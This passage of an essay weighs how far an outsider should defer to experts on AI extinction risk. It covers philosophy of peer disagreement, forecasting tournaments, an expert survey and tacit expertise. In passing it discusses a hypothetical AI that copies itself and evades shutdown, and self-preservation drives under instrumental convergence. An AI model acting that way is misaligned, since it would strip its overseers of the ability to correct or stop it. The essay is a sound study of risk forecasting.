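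The rule extends to advisors who are better or worse than you. Before thinking a question through, you could estimate how likely you would be to be right if you and your advisor disagreed. If you then do disagree, that estimate should be your confidence that you are right. It can take account of the circumstances of the disagreement, but not the disputed reasoning itself. If you know that your friend can't think in hot weather, a disagreement on a hot day counts for less. If you calculate your share of a modest dinner as $28 and your friend says $280, you can favour your own answer, because you would have expected beforehand to be right whenever a friend's answer struck you as insane.

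This means that an outsider who finds the case for doom weak can't simply conclude that its author isn't much of an expert and ignore him. The outsider in an earlier example could infer bias from a researcher's conviction because he was certain that the argument was weak. A fallible reader has learned only that either they or the author made a mistake. Under Elga's rule, they would ask how often someone like them is right in a dispute with someone who has spent decades on the subject. They would have to ask the same about the critics, whose expertise may be more relevant to some of the premises.

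Elga admits that the equal weight view seems to have unwelcome consequences. Respected friends disagree about almost every hard question, so the view appears to require suspending judgement on all of them, though he argues that it doesn't. And someone with 99 equals would have to give their own careful study of a question a weight of one hundredth, so they might as well poll the others instead of studying it.

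### Kelly's change of mind

Thomas Kelly once defended nearly the opposite view. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, he argues that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence, the mere fact that an equal disagrees gives them no good reason to change their mind. They need only assume that they did better on this occasion, as one of two equally good chess players can win a game.

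On this account, another person's belief is useful as a stand-in for evidence one lacks. Insurance companies use a driver's age in the same way, because teenagers as a group drive more recklessly. If a company knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would learn nothing more from their age. Kelly suggests that having all the evidence behind a belief might similarly "screen off" the belief. He points out that a believer who lists the reasons for a claim doesn't include their own belief in it. A reader who adds that belief to the list seems to be counting the same evidence twice.

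Kelly also argues that the distribution of opinion can be an accident. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in decision theory. He imagines a world with exactly the same arguments in which everyone who has studied the puzzle happens to favour one side. He doubts that a student who has worked through all the arguments there should reach a different conclusion from a student here. If a tyrant had killed everyone on the other side, the resulting consensus would be no evidence for the view that survived.

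This is the best philosophical support for judging the case for doom without asking who accepts it, but the example is weaker than it looks. If many capable people independently find one side more convincing, that is unlikely to be luck, so their agreement is some evidence about the arguments for a student who isn't sure they weighed them correctly.

Kelly did not consider the double-counting argument decisive, and his later work gives other people's opinions more weight. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) describes a mathematician who finds a genuine proof of an open conjecture and is rightly almost certain that the conjecture is true. Several colleagues then examine the proof independently, and each judges it unsound. The mathematician has the complete argument, understands it and has judged it correctly, which meets both of Yudkowsky's requirements. Kelly nevertheless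 thinks it would be unreasonable to remain almost certain. People can't directly observe whether they have reasoned well, and the colleagues' verdicts are evidence about that. Kelly calls this higher-order evidence, as distinct from first-order evidence about the conjecture itself.

Kelly still rejects the equal weight view, because it gives the first-order evidence no weight. Suppose that two people's evidence supports a hypothesis to degree 0.3, but one mistakenly gives it 0.7 and the other 0.9. On the equal weight view, once they split the difference, 0.8 is the reasonable credence for both. Kelly doubts that two people can become reasonable merely by comparing their mistakes. He also argues that a competent person's belief is evidence for the same kind of reason that red litmus paper is evidence of acid, which is that it is a reliable indicator. It would therefore be arbitrary to count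 only the beliefs and ignore the litmus.

On his total evidence view, both kinds of evidence count, in proportions that vary from case to case. If a friend says that each person owes $450 and the whole bill is less than that, arithmetic shows the friend is wrong, however reliable they usually are. But when a great many equals independently reach the same verdict on a difficult question, their agreement can outweigh the arguments.

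Kelly would object to the 1.00 in the table, where a reader and an equally good expert disagree. He would say that a reader who has correctly seen that the argument is sound is entitled to a higher figure, because the argument still counts as evidence. He may be right, and his point helps with restaurant bills. It helps much less with arguments for AI doom, because a reader who has misjudged the argument can feel just as sure, and an outsider who can't tell which kind of reader they are can't make much use of the entitlement.

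### Whether a verdict replaces the argument

Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, asks what happens to the evidence once someone has formed a judgement on it. A rational person judges from some evidence, E, that a claim is true. Call the fact that they made this judgement J. A stranger who heard about J would have some reason to believe the claim, so J looks like evidence. But the person made the judgement because of E, so counting both E and J seems to count E twice.

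One solution is that evidence screens judgements, so a person who has the evidence E gains nothing from also counting their judgement J. This is Yudkowsky's principle applied to one's own opinions. The other solution is that judgements screen evidence, so J replaces E, just as fingerprints stop mattering once a detective knows that the suspect was at the scene. Weatherson argues that the equal weight view depends on this second principle. Without it, the opposing judgements of two equals may cancel out, but E can still break the tie.

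Weatherson rejects the principle that judgements screen evidence, partly because of a case he gives in answer to an example from the philosopher David Christensen. In Christensen's example, a doctor who has been awake for 36 hours becomes less confident in a diagnosis. Weatherson's doctor, Helen, is likely to err in the opposite direction. She has been on duty for 12 hours, and doctors at that stage are usually too cautious. She judges that a drug is probably right for her patient, but knows that further tests could reveal a condition in which it would be harmful. If her judgement had replaced the medical evidence, she should correct it for excessive caution and prescribe the drug at once. That would be terrible practice, because she still has evidence that the drug might do harm.

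Weatherson's other objection is that the replacement never stops. If J replaces E, then the person's judgement based on J should replace J, and so on until no evidence is left. A defender could allow only judgements that a person would keep on reflection. Weatherson replies with the example of someone who knows that he is slightly overconfident about baseball. Under this rule, he would have to correct every credence except 0, ½ and 1, so he could never think that a strong team would probably beat a weak one. A defender could also say that the replacement stops at the first judgement, but the evidence itself is a more natural stopping place. Someone who can see two apples and two oranges in a basket should believe that it holds four pieces of fruit, whatever their record with sums.

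The noisy-reader calculation discards the argument and keeps only the reader's approval, which is what he objects to. This is a fair approximation when the reader has only an overall impression, but a poor one when they can see that a step follows. One such step in the case for doom is that training can't distinguish between two systems with the same outputs. A careful reader can see this about as clearly as they can see the fruit in the basket, and needn't discount it to 70%. The discount is appropriate when they judge whether human evolution is a good guide to AI training, because that is a matter of impression. An outsider should therefore estimate their own reliability separately for each step.

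### Letting the authority's reasons replace one's own

On a more radical view of deference, called preemption, a genuine authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons on the question rather than being weighed with them. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed this view for practical authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. The main argument for it is that people who keep weighing their own reasons will sometimes overrule the authority, and will usually be wrong when they do.

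The figures used above support this. A reader who is right 70% of the time and an expert who is right 90% of the time disagree on 34 out of every 100 arguments. The expert is right on 27 of those and the reader on 7. A reader who has to accept or reject each argument therefore does best by always siding with the expert.

Relying on the expert's word alone is not quite the best policy for setting a credence. If the expert rejects an argument, the likelihood ratio is 0.35 on the expert's word alone but 0.48 if the reader approved of the argument, so the reader's opinion still adds some information. It would add none if the expert had already considered everything the reader noticed. That may well be true of simple objections to the case for doom, which someone who has discussed it for twenty years will have heard many times.

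Preemption, in which an authority's judgment replaces the outsider's own reasons, is hard to apply here because the outsider must first identify the authority. Yudkowsky, Christiano and the deep-learning researchers who dismiss the whole subject disagree, so the outsider can't defer to all of them. An outsider who picks one and stops thinking also loses the ability to notice when that authority's predictions are absurd.

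### When every argument sounds convincing

A person can also doubt their own judgement so much that they stop responding to arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2019) recalls a friend's complaint that many people lack the skill of believing arguments, by which the friend meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument however unwelcome it is. Alexander agreed at first but later decided that this would be a terrible idea, because skilled arguers can make false conclusions sound as convincing as true ones to anyone who doesn't know the field. He had found books of fringe ancient history persuasive, and then found the rebuttals just as persuasive. A reader in that position learns nothing from being convinced and does better to keep the opinion they started with.

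A single figure such as 70% can hide this problem, because it implies that both kinds of error are equally common. Suppose that a reader approves of 90% of sound arguments and 70% of unsound ones. Their approval has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.29, which raises a credence of 10% to 12.5%. Readers could plausibly make such errors about the case for doom, because its proponents are practised persuaders, its subject is remote from everyday experience, and no superintelligence exists to test anyone's claims against. But some of the critics write just as well, so a reader who discounts the book on these grounds has to discount the hostile reviews too.

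Yudkowsky similarly makes an exception for global warming in the comments under *Argument Screens Off Authority*, where he says laypeople do better to choose an authority than to check the evidence. With so many relevant observations, errors accumulate quickly. A reader who judges each step of an argument correctly 95% of the time will get every step right 74% of the time if there are six steps, but only 36% of the time if there are twenty. Laypeople also rarely see all the observations, and someone else has usually chosen the ones they do see.

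Years later, another reader asked in the same thread how to form a rational view of the climate when experts disagree. One reply divided the question into parts. Experts agree that human activity is warming the planet. Their estimates of how bad the consequences will be are uncertain but overlap a good deal. It isn't clear who the experts are on what to do about it, since economists and engineers have as good a claim as climate scientists. The question of AI doom can be divided in the same way. Machine-learning researchers know most about what training does to a system's goals, but they have no special knowledge of whether governments would stop a dangerous project.

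Yudkowsky's advice about the climate works because an established science has settled the first of those questions. Researchers don't agree on the central premises about AI, so an outsider who gives up on the arguments and turns to the authorities finds much the same dispute.

### Testing one's own competence

All of this leaves a reader needing some idea of how reliable they are, which they can estimate.

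*Epistemic deference*, a short note, suggests that people don't need to defer if they know the "full story", including the reasoning behind positions they reject. The usual check is an Ideological Turing Test, in which a person defends an opposing view well enough that its supporters mistake them for one of their own. Someone who accepts the case for doom should be able to explain why Christiano expects humans to be able to check an AI's proposals, and someone who rejects it should be able to explain why training can correct a system's false beliefs more easily than its goals. A reader who can't do this probably belongs in the upper half of the table.

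The same note suggests picking part of an argument at random and examining it much more thoroughly than the rest. The choice should be random because people otherwise check the parts they already understand or doubt. If ten of the 43 points in the 2022 list were flawed, a random sample of five would include at least one flawed point about three times in four. Before examining each point, the reader should write down their first impression of it. The share of these impressions that hold up is a rough estimate of how far to trust their first impressions of the points they didn't examine.

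Readers can also practise on arguments whose outcome is known, such as old forecasts about technology, if someone else selects them and hides the results. They need to count the good arguments they approved of separately from the bad ones, because approving of nine good arguments out of ten means little if they also approved of seven bad ones. The practice arguments have to resemble the case for doom, which is informal and speculative, because skill at finding mistakes in algebra may not carry over.

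A reader can check for the problem that Alexander describes by writing down their probability of AI doom after the book, after a hostile review and after a reply to that review. If the estimate swings each time towards whatever they read last, they are responding to persuasiveness and should adjust it only slightly. Their judgement deserves more trust if the swings shrink and they can name the step in the argument that caused each one.

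Elga's rule suggests that the reader write one more note before reading anything, estimating how often they would be right in a disagreement with Yudkowsky and in one with Christiano. Someone who wrote 30% for Yudkowsky but finishes the book 90% sure that he is wrong needs something besides the weakness of the argument to justify the change, such as a plain factual error that Yudkowsky would have to admit.

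## Testing whether people who share the arguments come to agree

An outsider can also judge how far the published arguments settle the question by checking whether other people who study them come to agree. If the arguments decide the question for competent readers, people who disagree at first should end up closer together. If they stay far apart, some of them are misjudging the arguments, or something besides the arguments determines what they believe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make and revise predictions, has run this test twice.

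### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants answered 59 forecasting questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Just over half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. The others were specialists in the various risks. All participants first made forecasts alone and then, over four stages, revised their figures and written reasons in teams.

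The institute paid for accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for the distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. The organisers hoped that combining one group's knowledge with the other's skill at prediction would produce a consensus, but Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that it did not.

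*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either the AI specialists or the superforecasters. At the end, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eightfold difference in odds. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Part of the gap concerned timing. When the superforecasters were asked to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their extinction forecast, but only to about 1%.

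Critics had an explanation that, if right, meant the tournament hardly tested the case for doom. Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI extinction, and that a few months of discussion, shared with dozens of other questions, was too little for even a clever person to absorb them. One participant complained that team discussion dwindled as the tournament went on, and another had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

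### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The institute designed its next study, an adversarial collaboration, partly to answer these complaints. In this kind of study, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

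Eleven of the participants were sceptics who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven participants were concerned about AI and had more specialised knowledge of it. The researchers found this second group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then through a wider search.

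The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists in three seminars. Members of the two groups argued on an online forum and met in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Their main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times at the end.

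Even that small movement owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of them said that the way policymakers and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4 had encouraged them, so at most three were responding to anything the sceptics had said. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who had only corrected a typing error.

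Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. In a final survey, the researchers asked participants for the best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of the other's case largely matched what the other group had written. Sceptics could explain that alignment is technically hard and that competition makes developers careless, while concerned participants could explain that extinction requires many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is difficult. The exercise resembled the Ideological Turing Test, although nobody had to pass for an opponent. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

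The two groups agreed about more than their main forecasts suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI and the concerned group 40%, though severe outcomes were a much broader category than doom and included a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The groups differed widely on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

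### What would change their minds

The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. Participants and staff proposed about 250 and tested the most promising. The table gives median forecasts for five of them, all to be settled by 2030. In the third and fifth columns, the first figure is the chance of existential catastrophe if the answer is yes, and the second if it is no.

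| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
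| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Technologies able to cause extinction come closer | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

The answer to the question about testing would bring the two groups closer together than the answer to any other question, but the researchers calculated that it would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system. The concerned group cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding.

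For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether people it trusted would change their minds. After weeks with the arguments, these participants still expected to learn something from other people's opinions. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among trusted colleagues would indicate surprising new information. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's equation, because an argument someone has read today cannot screen off a belief that rests on evidence discovered in 2029. But it means that a reader who has finished the published case can still learn from experts when they change their minds.

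These forecasts are more than three years old, and the institute has since reported closer agreement on a related question. In 2026 it published *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which includes forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8. Experts gave a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Among people who had answered the question in an earlier round, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the groups. But a technology can have as much impact as electricity without killing anyone, and both groups in the collaboration had already expected powerful AI.

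### Whether other dissenters have met the arguments

The sceptics in the collaboration knew the case for doom because the institute had paid them to study it. Most machine-learning specialists have had less reason to study it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers.

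Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky assumes his readers already accept. Field's results show that 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but in his abstract he gives this figure as the share who had heard of it.

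Respondents who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

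Even this weak relationship may come largely from the safety researchers, who numbered about ten at most. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.13 for the whole sample. If they were also about two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, which is plausible, they would produce a correlation of roughly −0.24 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the others. The concern may also have come first, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

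To test directly whether reading changes opinions, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and he found no significant effect. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and each spent less than five minutes reading, so the result is little evidence of what a whole book would do.

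An outsider can still use the survey to decide how much a typical AI expert's dismissal should count. In the earlier example of a reader who is right 70% of the time, rejection by an expert who had studied the argument lowered the likelihood ratio for doom from 1.63 to 0.48. If 63% of experts have never properly encountered the argument and would reject it whether or not it was sound, a rejection from an expert picked at random lowers the ratio only to 1.33. The outsider should make the larger reduction only when a critic shows that they know the argument, as Christiano does.

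But a respondent can know an idea without knowing its name, so 63% may be too high. Half of Field's respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate them. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may cause some of the scepticism. That is reasonable for some of his respondents, but it can't explain why the sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject stayed near 0.1%.

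### Four explanations of lasting disagreement

If ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain the collaboration's result, the two groups may have started from different prior probabilities, differed in their skill at judging arguments, had private reasons for their views, or believed what they wanted to believe.

Perfectly rational people can agree on the strength of the arguments and still disagree about doom because their priors differ. If one person starts at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both agree that the arguments double the odds of doom, they will end at 0.2% and 40%, with the ratio between their odds unchanged. The groups did have different starting points. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals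 on most continents after humans reached them.

The crux forecasts provide a test of whether the groups differed only in where they started. If they did, a given answer would multiply both groups' odds of catastrophe by the same factor. But the sceptics' odds are about 10 times higher if testers find a self-copying AI than if they don't, while the concerned group's are only 1.1 times higher. The groups therefore also disagreed about what the finding would mean. The comparison is rough, because it uses group medians, the researchers inferred the "no" figures from other answers, and the two sides may have pictured different events. A sceptic might imagine a harmless laboratory result, while a concerned participant imagines an AI resisting a government. Even so, a difference in starting points alone does not fit these answers.

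Differences in skill are harder to test, because most of the sceptics were superforecasters and most of the concerned participants were AI specialists. Skill at prediction and knowledge of AI split the participants almost the same way as opinion about doom did, so neither study can show which of the three kept the groups from agreeing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes superforecasters and specialists as equally accurate overall, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. These later checks do not help much, because someone could be good at predicting next year's events and poor at following a six-step argument about superintelligence, or the reverse.

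Private reasons alone cannot sustain a disagreement, though they seem a natural explanation for one. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors must agree if they know each other's probabilities and rationality, and all know that they know them. They need not share their evidence, because each can treat the other's probability as a sign of what the other has seen. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives the result along with reasons to doubt that it applies in practice. The main reason is that people rarely have identical priors. In the collaboration, participants knew what the other side believed and still hardly changed their minds. If private reasons were part of the explanation, then either each side also doubted that the other had good reasons, or the two sides had different priors.

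The survey answers contain no sign of secret evidence. The concerned participants defended their forecasts with familiar reasons, such as rapid progress, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment. But the answers would not have included intuitions that participants couldn't put into words or evidence they were keeping confidential.

Karger and colleagues favour an explanation close to motivated reasoning. They argue that the lack of movement in participants' views would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

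Both findings have innocent explanations. Anyone who thinks AI becomes deadly only when it far exceeds human ability should make alarming forecasts about 2100 and ordinary ones about next year. Someone whose colleagues are mostly worried about AI could honestly overestimate how common the worry is. Sceptics may be biased by motive too, since it is more comfortable to believe that the world will go on as before. The findings are some evidence of bias among the worried, but they do not show that bias explains the gap.

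The data therefore count against explaining the disagreement by different priors alone, or by simple ignorance of the other side's arguments, at least in the collaboration. They do little to distinguish between skill, private reasons and motivated reasoning. To test for a difference in skill, researchers could have both groups judge informal arguments already known to be sound or unsound, and see whether one group does better.

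### How weak the evidence is

The study had only twenty-two participants and ran for eight weeks, which makes it a small test of a disagreement that has lasted for decades. The researchers also chose the participants because they disagreed. The sceptics had already spent months in the tournament without changing their minds, and anyone the arguments had persuaded earlier would not have been in that group. The result therefore can't show what share of undecided readers would find the case convincing.

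The participants also did not test the case in its strongest or most extreme form. The sceptics' main reading was Karnofsky's series, and Yudkowsky and Soares did not publish their book until two years later. No concerned participant's estimate began above 65% or ended above 55%. Both figures are far below the 95% or more that Alexander attributes to MIRI. Some of that difference comes from the question, which had a deadline and did not assume that anyone would build a superintelligence. But most of the concerned participants expected AI to surpass humans by 2100, and they still gave humanity much better odds than MIRI does.

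Experts also change their minds slowly when they have better evidence to argue about. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% of the responses described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory. So two groups could easily fail to converge even if one had the better argument.

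The outsider should conclude little from this about the strength of the published case. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of so little movement is 60% if the case is strong enough to settle the question for competent readers, and 95% if it is not. An outsider who began with even odds that the case is that strong should lower the probability to 39%. The collaboration is better evidence about what reading can achieve in practice. Its sceptics spent 80 hours on the subject, with specialists to question and opponents to correct them. Few outsiders will ever give the arguments that much attention.

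## Judging claims of expertise that cannot be written down

Yudkowsky has spent more than twenty years on the case for doom, far longer than any sceptic in the adversarial collaboration. People who still defer to him can argue that those years gave him an ability that no reader can get from his writing. Someone who works on a problem for that long tries many ideas, sees most of them fail, and eventually can tell almost at once that a proposal won't work, as an experienced doctor can see that a patient is seriously ill before any test results arrive. If asked for reasons, they construct an argument to explain a judgement they have already made. A reader can follow every step of that argument and still lack the ability to make such judgements.

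On this account, Yudkowsky's 2007 diagram needs a second path beside the one that runs through the argument:

Truth → Experience → Expert Belief

An expert's belief still carries information after we read the argument, because it also draws on experience that the argument leaves out. This is why Yudkowsky allowed that Jaynes's extra decades of experience should count for something. But experience can carry information about doom only if the expert would have had different experiences in a world where doom wasn't coming.

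### Lasers that nobody could build from a paper

Tacit expertise exists, and the sociologist Harry Collins documented it in a setting where anyone could see who had it. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced the spread of the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had built one using only written sources, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried.

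The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or people had moved between the two. Even then, their first attempts often failed and they had to go back with more questions, partly because the experts didn't fully understand their own machines. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group of British physicists found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

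An expert can be right about what works even when their explanation of why it works is wrong. The same could be true of people who believe in AI doom. An outsider who refutes one of their stated arguments may have refuted something their conclusion never depended on.

Collins did not claim that written instructions could never be enough. Some of the laboratories were competing and withheld details. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, and an American group set out to follow it, though they telephoned the authors first.

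### Kinds of tacit knowledge

Decades later, Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* separated three things the term had covered. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken only because somebody is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the listener needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge consists of things people can do with their bodies but can't describe. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living among those who have it. Chicago Reference, describing the book in which Collins developed the scheme, gives the example of cycling, where balancing is somatic and knowing how to behave in traffic is collective. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but he sees no way at present to spell out the collective kind.

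He also reports that much of the laser builders' knowledge was relational, and that all three kinds of knowledge feel the same to the person who has them. A believer who sincerely says some insight is impossible to convey may therefore be mistaken. If the insight is relational, a patient questioner should be able to extract it piece by piece.

Judging the case for doom takes no bodily skill, so whatever the believers know tacitly is probably relational or collective. The collective kind would be a way of seeing the problem that people pick up by working at MIRI or spending years in the discussions around it. That could be real expertise, but the existence of a tacit skill doesn't show that it helps people find the truth. Astrologers also learn a craft from one another that no textbook fully conveys, and it doesn't help them predict anything.

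Another of Collins's studies shows how people come to trust a skill they can't yet reproduce. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes a Moscow team that reported for about twenty years that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away very slowly. No Western laboratory could match their measurements. In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit reproduced the result, but the Glasgow team came to believe it anyway. They still believed it after the Russian admitted that a crystal he had left with them was worse than he had said. In June 1999, they repeated the measurement with his help. One technique was to grease the thread that suspended the crystal by running it behind an experimenter's ear, which worked only with some people's skin.

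The leader of the Glasgow team said that he had come to trust the Russian by watching him at the apparatus. When the Russian suggested a change, the reading improved, and when he warned that a change would make things worse, it did. Each time, he had made a small prediction that was confirmed on the spot. People who have worked beside Yudkowsky may have equally good grounds for trusting him that they can't pass on. An outsider who hears from them should ask how his judgments were tested. If they were checked only against other people's agreement, his colleagues' trust is much weaker evidence.

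### When experience produces good judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people such as firefighters, whose intuitions often work well under pressure. Although they had spent their careers on opposite sides of the question, they agreed in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert notices reliably go with particular outcomes. The expert must also have practiced for a long time with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, so practice can't make up for an irregular environment.

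People can develop expertise even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a great deal of chance, but people can learn it because good play reliably improves their prospects. Kahneman and Klein also concluded that an expert's feeling of being right is not a reliable sign of accuracy, so the confidence of people who believe in AI doom is not a good reason to give their views weight.

Chess masters and experienced firefighters develop intuitions that deserve trust because they face similar situations repeatedly and soon learn whether they judged them correctly. A chess player meets similar patterns in thousands of games and learns the result of each within hours, and a firefighter finds out within minutes whether a floor will hold. Long-range political forecasters do about as well as chance. Someone who forecasts politics twenty years ahead might see two forecasts resolved in a career,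 and the circumstances behind each will never recur in the same form.

AI doom looks much more like the political case. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has had practice judging whether one would kill everyone. But some parts of the argument for doom come much closer to meeting the conditions.

| Judgement | Do similar cases recur? | When does the answer come? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a proposed safeguard has a gap in its logic | Often | Hours to months, if someone finds the gap |
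| How a change in training affects a present model | Often | Hours to weeks |
| When AI will gain a particular ability | Sometimes | Years |
| Whether fixes for weak systems will work on much stronger ones | Partly, with each new generation | Years, and then only in part |
| Whether a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would kill everyone | Not so far | Too late to learn from |

A believer could be excellent at the judgements near the top of the table and have no special ability at those near the bottom. Near-certainty about doom depends mostly on the latter. Several reviewers of the book could not follow one of the judgements near the bottom, the step from systems that people can safely study to systems that they can't.

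An outsider who can't tell whether a believer's judgement is well trained can allow for both possibilities. Suppose the outsider has read the published case and puts the chance of doom at 25%. Suppose also that, among people who know that case equally well, those with trained judgement are convinced 80% of the time if doom is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't, while those without it are convinced half the time either way. The believer's conviction should then move the outsider from 25% to 57% if the outsider is sure the believer's judgement is trained, to 38% if there is an even chance that it is, and to 27% if there is a one-in-ten chance.

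### Yudkowsky tries to explain

In late 2021, Yudkowsky tried to convey this kind of knowledge to Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, in a series of written conversations. In one of them, they argue about how minds pursue goals. Yudkowsky holds that anything able to solve many new problems must in effect imagine possible futures and steer towards the ones it values, which he calls consequentialism. In its mathematical form, expected utility, an agent multiplies the value of each outcome of a plan by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the plan with the highest total. If he is right, powerful AI systems will tend to work this way even if nobody designs them to.

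Yudkowsky told Ngo that understanding the concept as Yudkowsky does would require homework exercises, which Yudkowsky didn't know how to prescribe. One possible set he suggested was to take a few dozen agents whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility and work out how to drain money from each. For example, an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps it has the fruit it started with and less money. Yudkowsky thought that most people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had never used a simple idea that keeps working in unfamiliar cases. He wrote that "trying to convey the real source of the knowledge feels doomed".

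Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. He found it strange that a theory could imply so much about systems nobody can test and nothing new about things people can test. Yudkowsky answered that its deep predictions mostly match shallow ones people have already made. For instance, it predicts that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex and gets no credit for it because everyone already knew. Ngo replied that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits known facts, and that predicting new ones is almost the only reliable protection against this.

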